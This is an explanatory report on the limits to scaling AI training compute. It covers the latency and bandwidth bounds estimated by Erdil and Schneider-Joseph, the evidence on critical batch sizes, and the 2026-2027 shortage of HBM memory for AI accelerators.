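Erdil and Schneider-Joseph made the main quantitative estimate of this limit. For a three-month run on H100s, they estimate that utilization starts to fall at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and that beyond about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP no number of GPUs could finish within the three months. The highest estimated training compute for a model released by late 2026 is 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a twentieth of the first limit. Both limits depend strongly on how many tokens a model can usefully process in one training step, which researchers have measured only on much smaller runs.

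### More compute in the same time

The calculation uses the same simplified transformer as the traffic formulas, a stack of feed-forward blocks with two weight matrices each. It leaves out parts such as attention scores and normalization, which account for little of the arithmetic in wide models with short sequences. It also assumes that all experts receive the same number of tokens and that GPUs never fail. Most of these simplifications make training look easier than it is, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph regard their results as upper bounds.

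They also assume 20 training tokens per parameter. This is the "Chinchilla" rule, which DeepMind researchers proposed in 2022 as the best use of a fixed amount of compute. At six FLOP per parameter for every token, a dense model with *N* parameters needs

training compute = 6 × *N* × 20*N* = 120*N*² FLOP

Ten times as many parameters therefore require 100 times as much compute. Developers can't train for 100 times as long, because the model would be outdated before it was finished. Training runs rarely last more than six months, according to *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a plain account of the same work by Epoch AI, the research organisation where Erdil worked. The calculation allows three months.

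To do 100 times as much arithmetic in three months, developers need 100 times as many GPUs. But if the batch stays the same size, each step involves only ten times as much arithmetic, so each GPU does a tenth as much per step. The run also has ten times as many steps, so each has to finish in a tenth of the time. Smaller pieces of work require moving more data per operation, and shorter steps leave less time for delays.

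### The latency limit

Training steps must run in sequence, because each starts from the weights the previous one produced, and so must the layers within a step. Each block has two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass that must finish before the next block can start. A model with *L* blocks therefore has a chain of 4*L* multiplications in every step. If each takes at least *t* seconds, however many GPUs share it, a step takes at least 4*Lt* seconds.

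With *B* tokens per batch, the run needs 20*N* ÷ *B* steps. They all have to fit into the training time *T*, so

*N* ≤ *BT* ÷ 80*Lt*

Putting this into the formula for training compute gives the latency limit:

largest run = 0.019 × (*B*/*L* × *T*/*t*)² FLOP

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph set *t* at 9 microseconds. On an A100, they measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for a tiny matrix multiplication, and they allow about the same for the network. With 100 blocks, a step then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so about 2.2 billion steps fit into three months. At four million tokens per step, the model could process 8.8 quadrillion tokens, enough for 438 trillion parameters. The limit is 120 times the square of the parameter count, or 2.3 × 10³¹ FLOP. Latency matters very little today, because a step in Meta's Llama 3 run took about 6.2 seconds, some 1,700 times this minimum.

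Utilization would be very poor at the limit. To stay busy, each GPU has to process at least 2*L* microbatches per step, with six multiplications per microbatch, so the shortest efficient step takes 12*Lt* seconds instead of 4*Lt*. Tripling the step time cuts the largest efficient run to a ninth of the limit, or about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

The formula squares all of its inputs, so it magnifies any error in them. If the latency were 27 microseconds, for example, the limit would also fall to a ninth.

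### Where utilization starts to fall

Bandwidth reduces efficiency much earlier than latency does. Suppose a server holds a square block of a weight matrix with sides *d* and processes *b* tokens at a time. For each microbatch, it performs 6*d*²*b* MACs and receives 8*db* numbers from other servers. Larger blocks therefore need fewer numbers per MAC, and the smallest block that keeps the server busy has sides of

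*d* = 4*C* ÷ 3*W*

Here *C* is the server's speed in MACs per second and *W* is how many numbers it can receive per second. For a server with eight H100s, *d* is about 26,400 with 16-bit numbers. HBM bandwidth sets a minimum of 591 for *b*, because the server has to read and rewrite its accumulated gradients for every microbatch.

A dense model with about 13 trillion parameters, 100 layers and batches of four million tokens divides into enough pieces of this size for 307,000 servers, or 2.5 million GPUs. In three months at full speed, these GPUs perform 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the amount needed to train the model. To train a larger model in three months, the pieces would have to be smaller than the minimum, and the GPUs would wait for data.

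Faster arithmetic alone lowers this limit. Doubling a chip's arithmetic speed without changing its bandwidth doubles both *d* and *b*, which makes the largest efficient run sixteen times smaller. Data movement would start to limit the faster chip at a smaller scale, though no run would take longer than before. This is why the H100 has a slightly lower limit than the older A100.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph checked these formulas with a simulation that tries every way of dividing a model and covers each level of memory from HBM to registers. It also lets batches and layer counts grow with the model. They say that efficient scaling ends when utilization falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. These are the points where that happens:

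| Hardware | Dense model (FLOP) | Mixture-of-experts model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| A100 | 3 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| H100 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| H100 with a tenth of the latency | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| H100 with NVLink between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| H100 with both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |
| H100 with a tenth of the latency and an unlimited network | 9 × 10³¹ | 6 × 10³² |

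For dense models, lower latency raises the limit on training run size fivefold and faster links raise it twentyfold, but both together raise it 2,500-fold, because removing one bottleneck helps only until the run reaches the other. Latency probably can't fall below a tenth of today's level with anything like present technology, because it would then be only a few times as long as a single read from DRAM.

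Developers can train beyond the bandwidth limit if they are willing to pay for more GPUs. Each one adds its own memory and network links, so the cluster still gets faster. But utilization falls roughly as the inverse cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs, so doubling the total speed takes about 2.5 to 2.8 times as many. Past the latency limit, extra GPUs don't help, because the chain of operations already takes up the whole three months. According to Epoch AI, latency is also the hardware measure that has improved most slowly since the V100.

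Cost could stop developers before latency does. At the September 2024 rental price of about $3.50 an hour for an H100, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars.

### How fast can batches grow?

A larger batch reduces the number of steps and gives each GPU more work per step. It helps only up to a point, because the purpose of a batch is to estimate the direction in which the weights should move. With few tokens the estimate is noisy, and averaging over more tokens improves it. Once the estimate is accurate, more tokens add almost nothing. McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI expressed this in 2018 as

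progress per step = maximum progress ÷ (1 + *S*/*B*)

The noise scale, *S*, measures how much the gradients differ between tokens. A batch a tenth the size of *S* gives 9% of the maximum progress per step, a batch equal to *S* gives 50%, and one ten times as large as *S* gives 91%. The critical batch size is around *S*. Using ten times that many tokens per step would cut the number of steps by less than half, so the run would use more than five times as many tokens in total.

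The critical batch size grows as a model improves, because the remaining errors become subtler and it takes more text to detect them. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows with the sixth root of training compute. Two other research groups had found faster growth, which changes the result enormously:

| Assumed growth of the critical batch size | End of efficient scaling, dense model on H100s (FLOP) |
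|---|---|
| Compute to the power 1/6 (baseline) | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Training tokens to the power 0.47 (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Compute to the power 0.33 (DeepSeek, 2024) | 3 × 10³³ |

The effect is so large because a larger batch allows a larger run, which in turn allows an even larger batch. With the DeepSeek rule, even the latency limit would rise to as much as 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, and a run of that size would use more energy than the world uses in a year.

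The DeepSeek rule is the least convincing of the three, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph themselves call the resulting limit "rather optimistic". Many of the models behind the rule had trained on more tokens than the Chinchilla rule recommends. DeepSeek was also looking for the batch size that gave the best results, not the size at which larger batches stop saving time. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) explains the difference and notes that the cost of experiments has severely limited research on optimal batch sizes.

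Later work gives more support to the rule based on training tokens. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) finds that the number of steps needed at large batch sizes depends mostly on the number of training tokens and hardly on model size. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) states Zhang and colleagues' rule as 22.91 × tokens^0.47 and uses it, with a 20% safety margin, to choose batch sizes for runs of 1 to 152 billion tokens. Epoch AI gives the coefficient as 17.75, which makes the batch about a quarter smaller.

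Llama 3 405B provides a rough check. Its 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP correspond to about 16 trillion tokens, for which the rule gives a critical batch size of 29 to 37 million tokens and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's baseline gives about 9.5 million. Meta used 16.8 million, so either the baseline is too low or Meta accepted some waste. The gap is wider for a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, where the rule gives 105 to 136 million tokens and the baseline gives 27 million. But such a run would use about 1,700 times as many tokens as the longest run in the 2025 paper, and nobody has publicly tested the rule at that scale.

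The critical batch size may also grow more slowly as a run proceeds. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) reports direct measurements on two models from the open OLMo family, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. In both, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off. This is a reason not to assume that more training always allows larger batches, though it is consistent with the rule of Zhang and colleagues, which compares complete runs of different lengths. The researchers used their measurements to start with small batches and enlarge them during training, which brought the smaller model to a slightly better loss with 43% fewer steps.

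The choice of optimizer may also matter. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports training on 10.4 billion tokens with batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The best loss differed by no more than 0.001 for batches up to 1 million tokens and by 0.004 at 2 million. Zhang and colleagues' rule would put the critical batch size at about 1.2 million tokens, so this method seems to tolerate somewhat larger batches. But the training run was tiny by current standards, and the paper leaves the relationship between critical batch size and training tokens for later work.

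These experiments suggest that the baseline is conservative and that efficient scaling on H100s could continue well beyond 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. They don't show how far beyond, because the limit depends heavily on the exponent and all of the experiments were small.

### Depth, duration and data

**Fewer layers.** Both limits vary with the inverse square of the number of layers, so a model with half as many layers could use four times as much compute. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated how depth grows from the models that DeepMind trained for the Chinchilla study:

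layers = 3.67 × (millions of parameters)^0.27

This formula gives 96 layers for GPT-3, which has 96, and 120 for Llama 3 405B, which has 126. It describes what developers do, but it does not show that they have to. They could make models wider instead of deeper, and wide matrices are easier to divide. If depth stayed constant while batches grew at the baseline rate, the latency limit would rise by many orders of magnitude.

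There is little evidence on how much quality a shallow model would lose. In a broader study of what might limit training by 2030, Epoch AI cites experiments in which researchers removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models and performance fell only slightly. But the models may still have needed those layers during training.

Both limits also grow with the square of the training time, so a nine-month run could be nine times as large as a three-month run, and a one-year run 16 times as large. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that the length of frontier runs has been growing by a factor of about 1.4 a year and could reach a full year by around 2029, with a 90% interval from 2026 to 2036. According to the same analysis, runs longer than a year are unlikely under current conditions. Longer training would therefore provide a one-time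 increase of about one order of magnitude.

Developers often exceed the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters, because a smaller model is cheaper to run after training. Llama 3 405B was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. For the same compute, a higher ratio means a smaller model trained for more steps, with less arithmetic in each. In the derivation above, doubling the ratio halves the latency limit.

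In a mixture-of-experts model with a fixed batch size, both limits fall in proportion to the ratio of total to active parameters, which is 33 in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The simulation offsets this by letting the batch grow with the square root of the ratio. If sparse models do not tolerate larger batches, the limits in the right-hand column of the simulation table are too high. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say the effect of sparsity on batch size is unknown.

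### What rack-sized domains change

The H100 estimate assumes servers of eight GPUs. A Rubin rack joins 72 with fast links, so nine times as many GPUs can share one large block of a matrix without sending traffic outside the rack. With Rubin's specifications, the bandwidth formulas put the largest efficient training run at about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP at 16 bits and 5 × 10³⁰ at 8 bits. Both are above the 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP at which latency starts to reduce efficiency, so latency would become the tighter limit.

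Erdil and Schneider-Joseph reached a similar conclusion for an H100 system with NVLink between servers. The fast links let so many GPUs share the model that its weights would fit in SRAM, so HBM no longer entered the calculation. These formulas probably overestimate the limit, though. In the simulation, H100s with NVLink between all GPUs stopped scaling efficiently at 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Racks have therefore probably raised the limit by an order of magnitude or more, but not to the 10³¹ FLOP that the formula gives.

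Racks do much less for latency. The figure of 9 microseconds is reasonable for a few GPUs in one server, but the largest runs would have to combine results across many servers. For NVIDIA's standard communication software, Epoch AI gives the time for one all-reduce, including the multiplication itself, as

*t* = 7.4 + 2 × (0.6*g* + 5 log₂ *s*) microseconds

where *g* is the number of participating GPUs in each server and *s* is the number of servers. In its example, 300 million H100s split each matrix 2,000 ways, and each all-reduce involves 16 servers with 2.75 GPUs in each on average. That takes about 50 microseconds. With racks of 72, the same formula gives about 42.

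At 50 microseconds, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's latency limit drops from 2 × 10³¹ to about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI's limit for this example is ten times as high, at 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP, mainly because it allows nine months and batches of 60 million tokens. Epoch AI's overall range is 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP. Connecting all servers directly to each other would avoid the logarithmic term, but the network would be much more complicated to build. Better software can also help. Meta says the software it modified for Llama 3 saved tens of microseconds.

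### Training that synchronizes rarely

Accelerators can also reduce communication by exchanging results less often. In DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), each group of accelerators, called a worker, trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The workers then share how much their weights have changed since the last exchange. An outer optimizer combines these changes into one update, and all workers continue from the new weights. Synchronizing every 100 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic between workers about a hundredfold.

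This makes it possible to train over ordinary long-distance connections. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) introduced a version that also copes with slow or failed workers. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the method's developers trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. They used 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary synchronous training, and the model matched one trained in a single data centre on standard benchmarks. A failed worker delayed only the outer update. Ordinary training exchanges gradients at every step, and sending the 16-bit gradients of a model this size once takes about 38 seconds even at 5 Gbit/s.

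The demonstration is still far from frontier scale. Even with 100 tokens per parameter, training a 12-billion-parameter model takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of the largest known run.

Having more workers also tends to make the model worse, because their copies drift apart between exchanges. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that earlier studies stopped at about 16 to 20 workers and tests many more, on models of 178 million and 512 million parameters. Its method, IsoLoCo, uses a technique for merging separately trained models to combine the workers' changes, and it had a lower loss than DiLoCo at both sizes. The researchers expect this advantage to shrink as models grow, because DiLoCo handles many workers better in larger models. That trend is encouraging for large models, but even the larger one tested was hundreds of times smaller than Llama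 3 405B.

Synchronizing workers less often eases the bandwidth limit more than the latency limit, because each worker still has to run through the model's layers in sequence at every step. Training takes fewer sequential steps only if many workers, each with a full-sized batch, together learn as much as one worker would from the same tokens over a longer time. That amounts to using a batch far larger than the critical size, and the losses seen with many workers suggest that it is similarly inefficient. Epoch AI therefore states the latency limit only for training that preserves the logic of ordinary gradient descent.

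Developers can also spread a run over several sites and synchronize at every step if the links are fast enough. Epoch AI says that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 trained on multiple clusters. In its 2030 study, Epoch AI estimated that, in line with existing trends, connections of 4 to 20 petabits per second between data centres would support runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Such links would be about a million times as fast as those in the DiLoCo demonstration.

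### How close are the largest runs?

In late 2024, the largest known run had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected training to reach the first limit, 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, in about three years. Their own inputs imply about four years, which is how long a 400-fold increase takes if compute grows four- to fivefold a year.

Growth has since kept to that pace. Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Our World in Data, which uses Epoch AI's database, puts GPT-6 Astra at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 19 times the record of late 2024. At the speed NVIDIA measured for DeepSeek-V3 on its GB300 system, about 97,000 GPUs could do that much arithmetic in three months. Reaching 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would take another 21-fold increase, or about two more years at the average growth rate since 2010.

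A larger run may already exist, because about half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest, have no compute figure. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, the figures include both pretraining and fine-tuning and are not adjusted for numerical precision. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled only pretraining, not reinforcement learning, where generating text is the main bottleneck.

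Some leading models use much less compute. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's training-loss data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post that quotes from it, reports that most of the Claude models released that year had used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning. That is a two-hundredth of the first limit. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's next large pretraining run would use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is still only about a thirteenth of that limit.

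Real runs, such as Reflection's Beam, lose efficiency long before they reach the simulation's limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The simulation leaves out failures, uneven routing and delays in the host processor, so its limit is the point where data movement alone would start to waste a large share of the hardware.

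## Does the supply of memory limit how many accelerators can be built?

In late 2026, the supply of memory probably does limit how many accelerators can be built. Samsung has already sold all the HBM it will make in 2027, analysts expect its average price to more than double, and NVIDIA says its growth forecast reflects supply constraints. But the limit is flexible, because designers can put less memory on each accelerator, and AI companies can outbid phone and PC makers for DRAM.

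The number of accelerators that can be built depends on how much HBM the industry produces and how much of it goes into each package. This is separate from whether training has to wait for data. A training run can keep its arithmetic units busy even when GPUs are very hard to buy, and doubling the output of HBM would not make any stack faster.

### Why HBM output grows slowly

Three companies, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply the HBM for leading AI chips. They also make ordinary DRAM, which competes with HBM for the same wafers. HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as DDR5, partly because it has more banks, blocks of cells that can work in parallel. An HBM4 die has 256 banks, compared with 32 in a DDR5 die. According to Tom's Hardware, the extra banks need much more room for data paths, power wiring and the vertical connections between dies. The 288 GB in one Rubin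 GPU therefore uses about as much wafer area as 864 GB of DDR5, enough for 27 PCs with 32 GB each.

Prices in 2026 gave producers a reason to make less HBM. Customers negotiate ordinary DRAM prices every quarter but usually fix HBM prices for a year. *내년 HBM4 가격 두 배 전망⋯범용 D램·낸드는 고점* (권, 2026) reports that ordinary DRAM became more profitable than HBM as its contract prices roughly tripled in the first half of the year. HBM averaged about $1.67 per gigabit in 2026, and Tom's Hardware gives an August price of $392 for a 32 GB DDR5 kit, or $1.53 per gigabit. The same article's claim that HBM costs five times as much per bit as DDR5 therefore looks out of date. Wholesale DDR5 costs less than the kit, but HBM has to sell for at least three times as much per gigabit as DDR5 to earn the same revenue from a wafer.

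New plants take more than three years to build, according to Dan Kim of the research firm TechInsights, who expected the shortage to last far longer than a few quarters (박, 2026, *AI가 바꾼 공식…"메모리 공급난, 몇 분기로 안 끝난다*). Kim was speaking at a seminar held to support Korean chip investment, where participants had little reason to play down the shortage. But the announced plans are slow too. Samsung and SK hynix intend to spend 800 trillion won on four memory plants in southwestern Korea, and the government has promised only to prepare the site within five years. 권 also reported that SK hynix plans to double its memory capacity over five years, which is about 15% a year.

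Most of the extra HBM in 2027 will therefore have to come from plants that already exist or are nearly finished. TrendForce's *AI Wave & DRAM Deficits* (2026) forecasts that new plants and denser manufacturing processes will raise total DRAM output, measured in bits, by 24% in 2027. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) forecasts growth of 50 to 60% for HBM alone. HBM output can grow this much faster only by taking a larger share of the wafers, which leaves fewer for servers, phones and PCs. TrendForce still expects demand for HBM to grow faster than supply.

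### From a packaging shortage to a memory shortage

Advanced packaging ran short before memory did. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of the world's advanced logic wafers, HBM and advanced packaging goes to four American chip designers: NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon. In late 2024 and early 2025, these companies used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. TSMC then expanded that capacity, and the four companies' share fell to between 80 and 85%.

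HBM became the tightest input during 2025. The four designers' share of world HBM supply jumped in the first quarter, and they took nearly all of that supply in the second half. NVIDIA's share rose from about 45% in early 2024 to more than 75% in late 2025.

These shares do not prove a shortage. Almost all HBM goes into AI chips, so the largest designers would buy most of it in any market. Some of the increase also came from US export controls, which closed the Chinese market and left more HBM for American companies. Samsung had shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, before the controls closed that market. Better evidence of a shortage is that all three producers had effectively sold out by May 2026, and large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK hynix production lines and the EUV machines to equip them.

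Epoch AI also estimated the four designers' spending on components. It estimated the cost of each chip's HBM, logic dies, packaging and other parts from company accounts, supplier filings and analysts' reports, then multiplied by the number of chips produced. Spending rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

| Component | Share of cost, early 2024 | Share of cost, late 2025 |
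|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% | 63% |
| Logic dies | 14% | 13% |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% |

The rise in memory's share of component costs is fairly certain. When Epoch AI varied only the cost of memory within its 90% confidence interval, the share ranged from 48 to 56% in early 2024 and from 60 to 67% in late 2025. The ranges overlap only if memory is set to one extreme and every other component to the opposite extreme, which widens them to 42 to 62% and 54 to 73%. A larger share does not necessarily mean that memory is scarcer, because newer chips also carry more of it. NVIDIA's B300 has 288 GB, about twice as much as the H200.

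Epoch AI found that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year, even though packaging and then memory were in short supply. It calculated the total by multiplying the number of chips shipped by each chip's bandwidth, and its sensitivity test gave a 90% interval of 4.0 to 4.5 for the growth rate. The data cover five chip designers, including Huawei. NVIDIA reports H100 and H200 sales together, so Epoch AI estimated the split from public statements and press reports. Some of the chips counted may still be in storage.

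That pace will be hard to keep up in 2027. Bandwidth can grow faster than the number of bits because newer stacks are faster. Rubin, for example, has 2.4 times the bandwidth of Blackwell Ultra with the same capacity. TrendForce expects HBM4 to make up 51% of shipments (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). If no HBM4 had shipped in 2026, a 50 to 60% increase in bits would raise total bandwidth 2.6- to 2.7-fold. Some did, which lowers this figure, but a switch to shorter stacks would raise it.

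### Prices and contracts for 2027

Forecasts agree that HBM prices will roughly double in 2027. In July, *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026) cited industry sources who thought that prices could more than double. In November, TrendForce forecast that the average price would rise from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit. The investment bank Bernstein expects HBM4 to cost $4 to $5, about twice its 2026 price. At TrendForce's averages, the price of the HBM in a 288 GB GPU would rise from about $3,800 to $8,500.

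Much of the HBM supply for 2027 is already under contract. SK hynix said on its third-quarter earnings call that it had settled 2027 volumes and prices with its main customers. Samsung said that it had sold out at its target prices and that customers kept asking for more. Since these agreements normally cover a full year, they largely determine how much HBM will be available to accelerator makers in 2027. Samsung is also raising its DRAM prices by about 20% in the fourth quarter of 2026, with the largest increases for HBM and server memory, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Raises 4Q DRAM Prices by Around 20% QoQ* (2026).

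NVIDIA has responded by reserving memory years ahead. Its supply commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, mostly to secure memory (권 and 황, 2026, *엔비디아 "내년 매출 70% 성장"…메모리 병목에도 AI 수요 자신*). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* attributes the entire increase to memory, including a supply agreement with SK hynix. By November, commitments had reached $390 billion (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

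In August, Colette Kress, then NVIDIA's chief financial officer, said that memory prices had risen more than the company expected and would rise further. She forecast revenue growth of about 70% for fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, after accounting for supply constraints. She expected bottlenecks, including memory, to last at least until the end of that year. In November, NVIDIA raised the forecast to 75%, and Kress said its supply agreements ran to the end of the decade (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). So NVIDIA expects to keep growing fast despite the shortage, although part of its revenue growth will come from higher prices.

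The widely quoted forecast in TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) is harder to believe. It projects that memory, including flash, will take 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total spending rises by 50%. Spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment, would then fall by about 9%. This does not fit well with NVIDIA's forecast, even allowing for the memory included in the price of its GPUs.

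### The cut in Rubin Ultra's memory

NVIDIA planned to give Rubin Ultra 1 TB of HBM4E, but by August 2026 it was considering much less. TrendForce reported that NVIDIA had begun evaluating 8-high stacks as well as 12-high ones, and HBM4 as well as HBM4E. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* cites a report by The Information that some test versions had 192 or 256 GB. In September, Wang reported that NVIDIA was moving towards 8-high stacks.

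The cut of more than 80%, from 1 TB to 192 GB, compares different packages, because the 1 TB figure was for the four-die package that NVIDIA has reportedly dropped. The table assumes that the test versions have two dies and eight stacks. The last column gives the number of GPUs needed to hold DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights, gradients and optimizer state in memory, at 16 bytes per parameter.

| GPU | HBM per GPU | HBM per processor die | GPUs per petabyte of HBM | GPUs filled by DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
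|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | 288 GB | 144 GB | 3,472 | 89 |
| Rubin Ultra, original design | 1,024 GB | 256 GB | 977 | 25 |
| Rubin Ultra, larger test version | 256 GB | 128 GB | 3,906 | 100 |
| Rubin Ultra, smaller test version | 192 GB | 96 GB | 5,208 | 133 |

The cut is 50 to 63% per processor die. Both test versions would still have less memory than the current Rubin, which is unusual for a new generation.

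TrendForce gives two reasons for the change. The general DRAM shortage limits how many wafers producers can devote to HBM, and nobody knows whether 12-high HBM4E will pass its tests and reach good yields in time. TrendForce says NVIDIA mainly wants faster memory, so it would give up layers before speed. A shorter stack has the same number of data wires, so it loses capacity but little or no bandwidth, while removing whole stacks would reduce both.

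The choice of memory generation matters more for bandwidth. TrendForce expects 14 to 16 Gbit/s per wire from HBM4E but only 11 to 12 Gbit/s from improved HBM4. With eight stacks of 2,048 wires each, HBM4E would provide 29 to 33 TB/s and improved HBM4 23 to 25 TB/s, compared with Rubin's 19.2 TB/s.

NVIDIA had not confirmed any of these versions by early December. In November, the company still planned to release Rubin Ultra in 2027. It has also agreed to develop HBM4 and HBM4E with SK hynix in several configurations, so it can postpone the decision.

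TrendForce says that several cloud companies are also considering less HBM for their own accelerators, and that NVIDIA has halved the LPDDR5X on its next Vera Rubin boards, which developers use as host memory for offloading. Moving data from HBM to this cheaper memory doesn't avoid the shortage, because both depend on the DRAM industry's limited supply of wafers.

### More accelerators or more memory on each

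If HBM is the only scarce input, a simple relation determines the number of accelerators:

accelerators built = HBM produced ÷ HBM per accelerator

Reducing the memory on each GPU from 288 GB to 192 GB would allow 50% more GPUs to be built from the same amount of memory. Together, they would provide 50% more arithmetic and, if each kept the same number of stacks, at least 50% more memory bandwidth. Total memory capacity would not change, since a petabyte of HBM can hold the training state of 39 models the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with either GPU.

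With less memory per GPU, each model would have to be spread over more GPUs, which increases communication between them. *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Li, 2026) notes that cloud companies and AI developers might have to reconsider how many GPUs they need for large models. In simulations by Tithi and colleagues, most of the benefit of extra memory came below 320 GB per GPU, so a cut from 288 to 192 GB falls in the range where capacity matters most.

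Having less memory per GPU would hurt reinforcement learning more than pretraining. A 288 GB GPU running Llama 3 70B can hold the key-value caches of about 110 sequences of 4,000 tokens, but a 192 GB GPU could hold only 40. Cutting memory by a third would therefore cut the space for caches by almost two-thirds, unless developers split the model over several GPUs or stored its weights in fewer bits.

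Shorter stacks also reduce cost by less than they reduce capacity. Every stack needs a base die, whatever its height, so TrendForce expects 8-high HBM to cost 10 to 20% more per gigabyte than 12-high (박, 2026, *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*). Switching to 8-high stacks would therefore cut a GPU's memory by a third but its HBM cost by only 20 to 27%. At the average price forecast for 2027, 192 GB in 8-high stacks would cost about $6,300 to $6,800, still far more than 288 GB cost in 2026.

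Building 50% more GPUs would also require 50% more processor dies and packages. If those are scarce, putting less memory in each GPU lowers its cost but doesn't increase the number NVIDIA can build. TrendForce says shipping more GPUs is only a secondary aim for NVIDIA. The change to Rubin Ultra is therefore good evidence that HBM is expensive and its delivery uncertain, but weaker evidence that HBM alone determines how many GPUs NVIDIA can make.

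### Could the shortage end soon?

Memory has always been a cyclical business, in which high prices lead to new plants and then to a glut. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), a September analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists future overcapacity among the risks. Kim argues that AI has broken the cycle, because AI companies have begun to earn profits and will keep buying. That argument warrants caution in any boom, and it depends on AI revenue continuing to grow.

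The market for ordinary DRAM shows signs of calming. TrendForce forecasts quarterly price increases of 5 to 10% in early 2027 and no more than 5% by the second half, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around mid-2027. Bernstein predicts that they will peak within 12 months and decline gradually from 2028. Phone and PC makers have cut their production plans, and US export controls have reduced orders from Chinese cloud companies.

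None of this suggests that HBM will be plentiful in 2027. Even with slower increases, ordinary DRAM would end the year 8 to 31% more expensive than it started, and Bernstein itself expects HBM4 prices to double. When Chinese cloud companies cut their orders for 2027 server memory, North American buyers quickly took the supply. Tom's Hardware reports that price rises slowed in mid-2026 because electronics makers could not pass any more of the cost on to customers, and that supply had not improved.

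Falling demand for phones and PCs can help accelerator makers, however, because it frees wafers. Chinese producers could have a similar effect. TechInsights expects CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, to add mostly ordinary DRAM for now. More competition in ordinary DRAM would encourage Samsung and SK hynix to move wafers to HBM, even if CXMT never sells HBM to an American company. But the Korean companies would need more equipment for stacking and testing, so the extra wafers would not become HBM immediately.

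Designers can also replace some HBM with SRAM or flash. Both are more useful for serving models than for training them, but serving systems that need less HBM leave more for training.

The memory shortage is therefore more likely to ease from 2028 than in 2027. It could ease sooner if AI spending falls, or later if demand from custom AI chips, designed by companies such as Google and Amazon, grows as Counterpoint expects. In March, the firm predicted that these chips would need 35 times as much HBM in 2028 as in 2024.

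### Memory compared with logic wafers and power

Logic wafers were easier to obtain than HBM in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic capacity, with most of the rest going to phones, PCs and networking chips. The designers could get more wafers by outbidding the companies that make those products. HBM has no comparable group of other buyers to outbid, so the designers have to wait for producers to convert DRAM capacity or build new plants.

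This advantage is shrinking as accelerators take a larger share of the newest processes. Rubin uses TSMC's 3 nm process, and Epoch AI expects advanced logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years. Designs with less HBM would make that happen sooner, because they need more processor dies for the same amount of memory.

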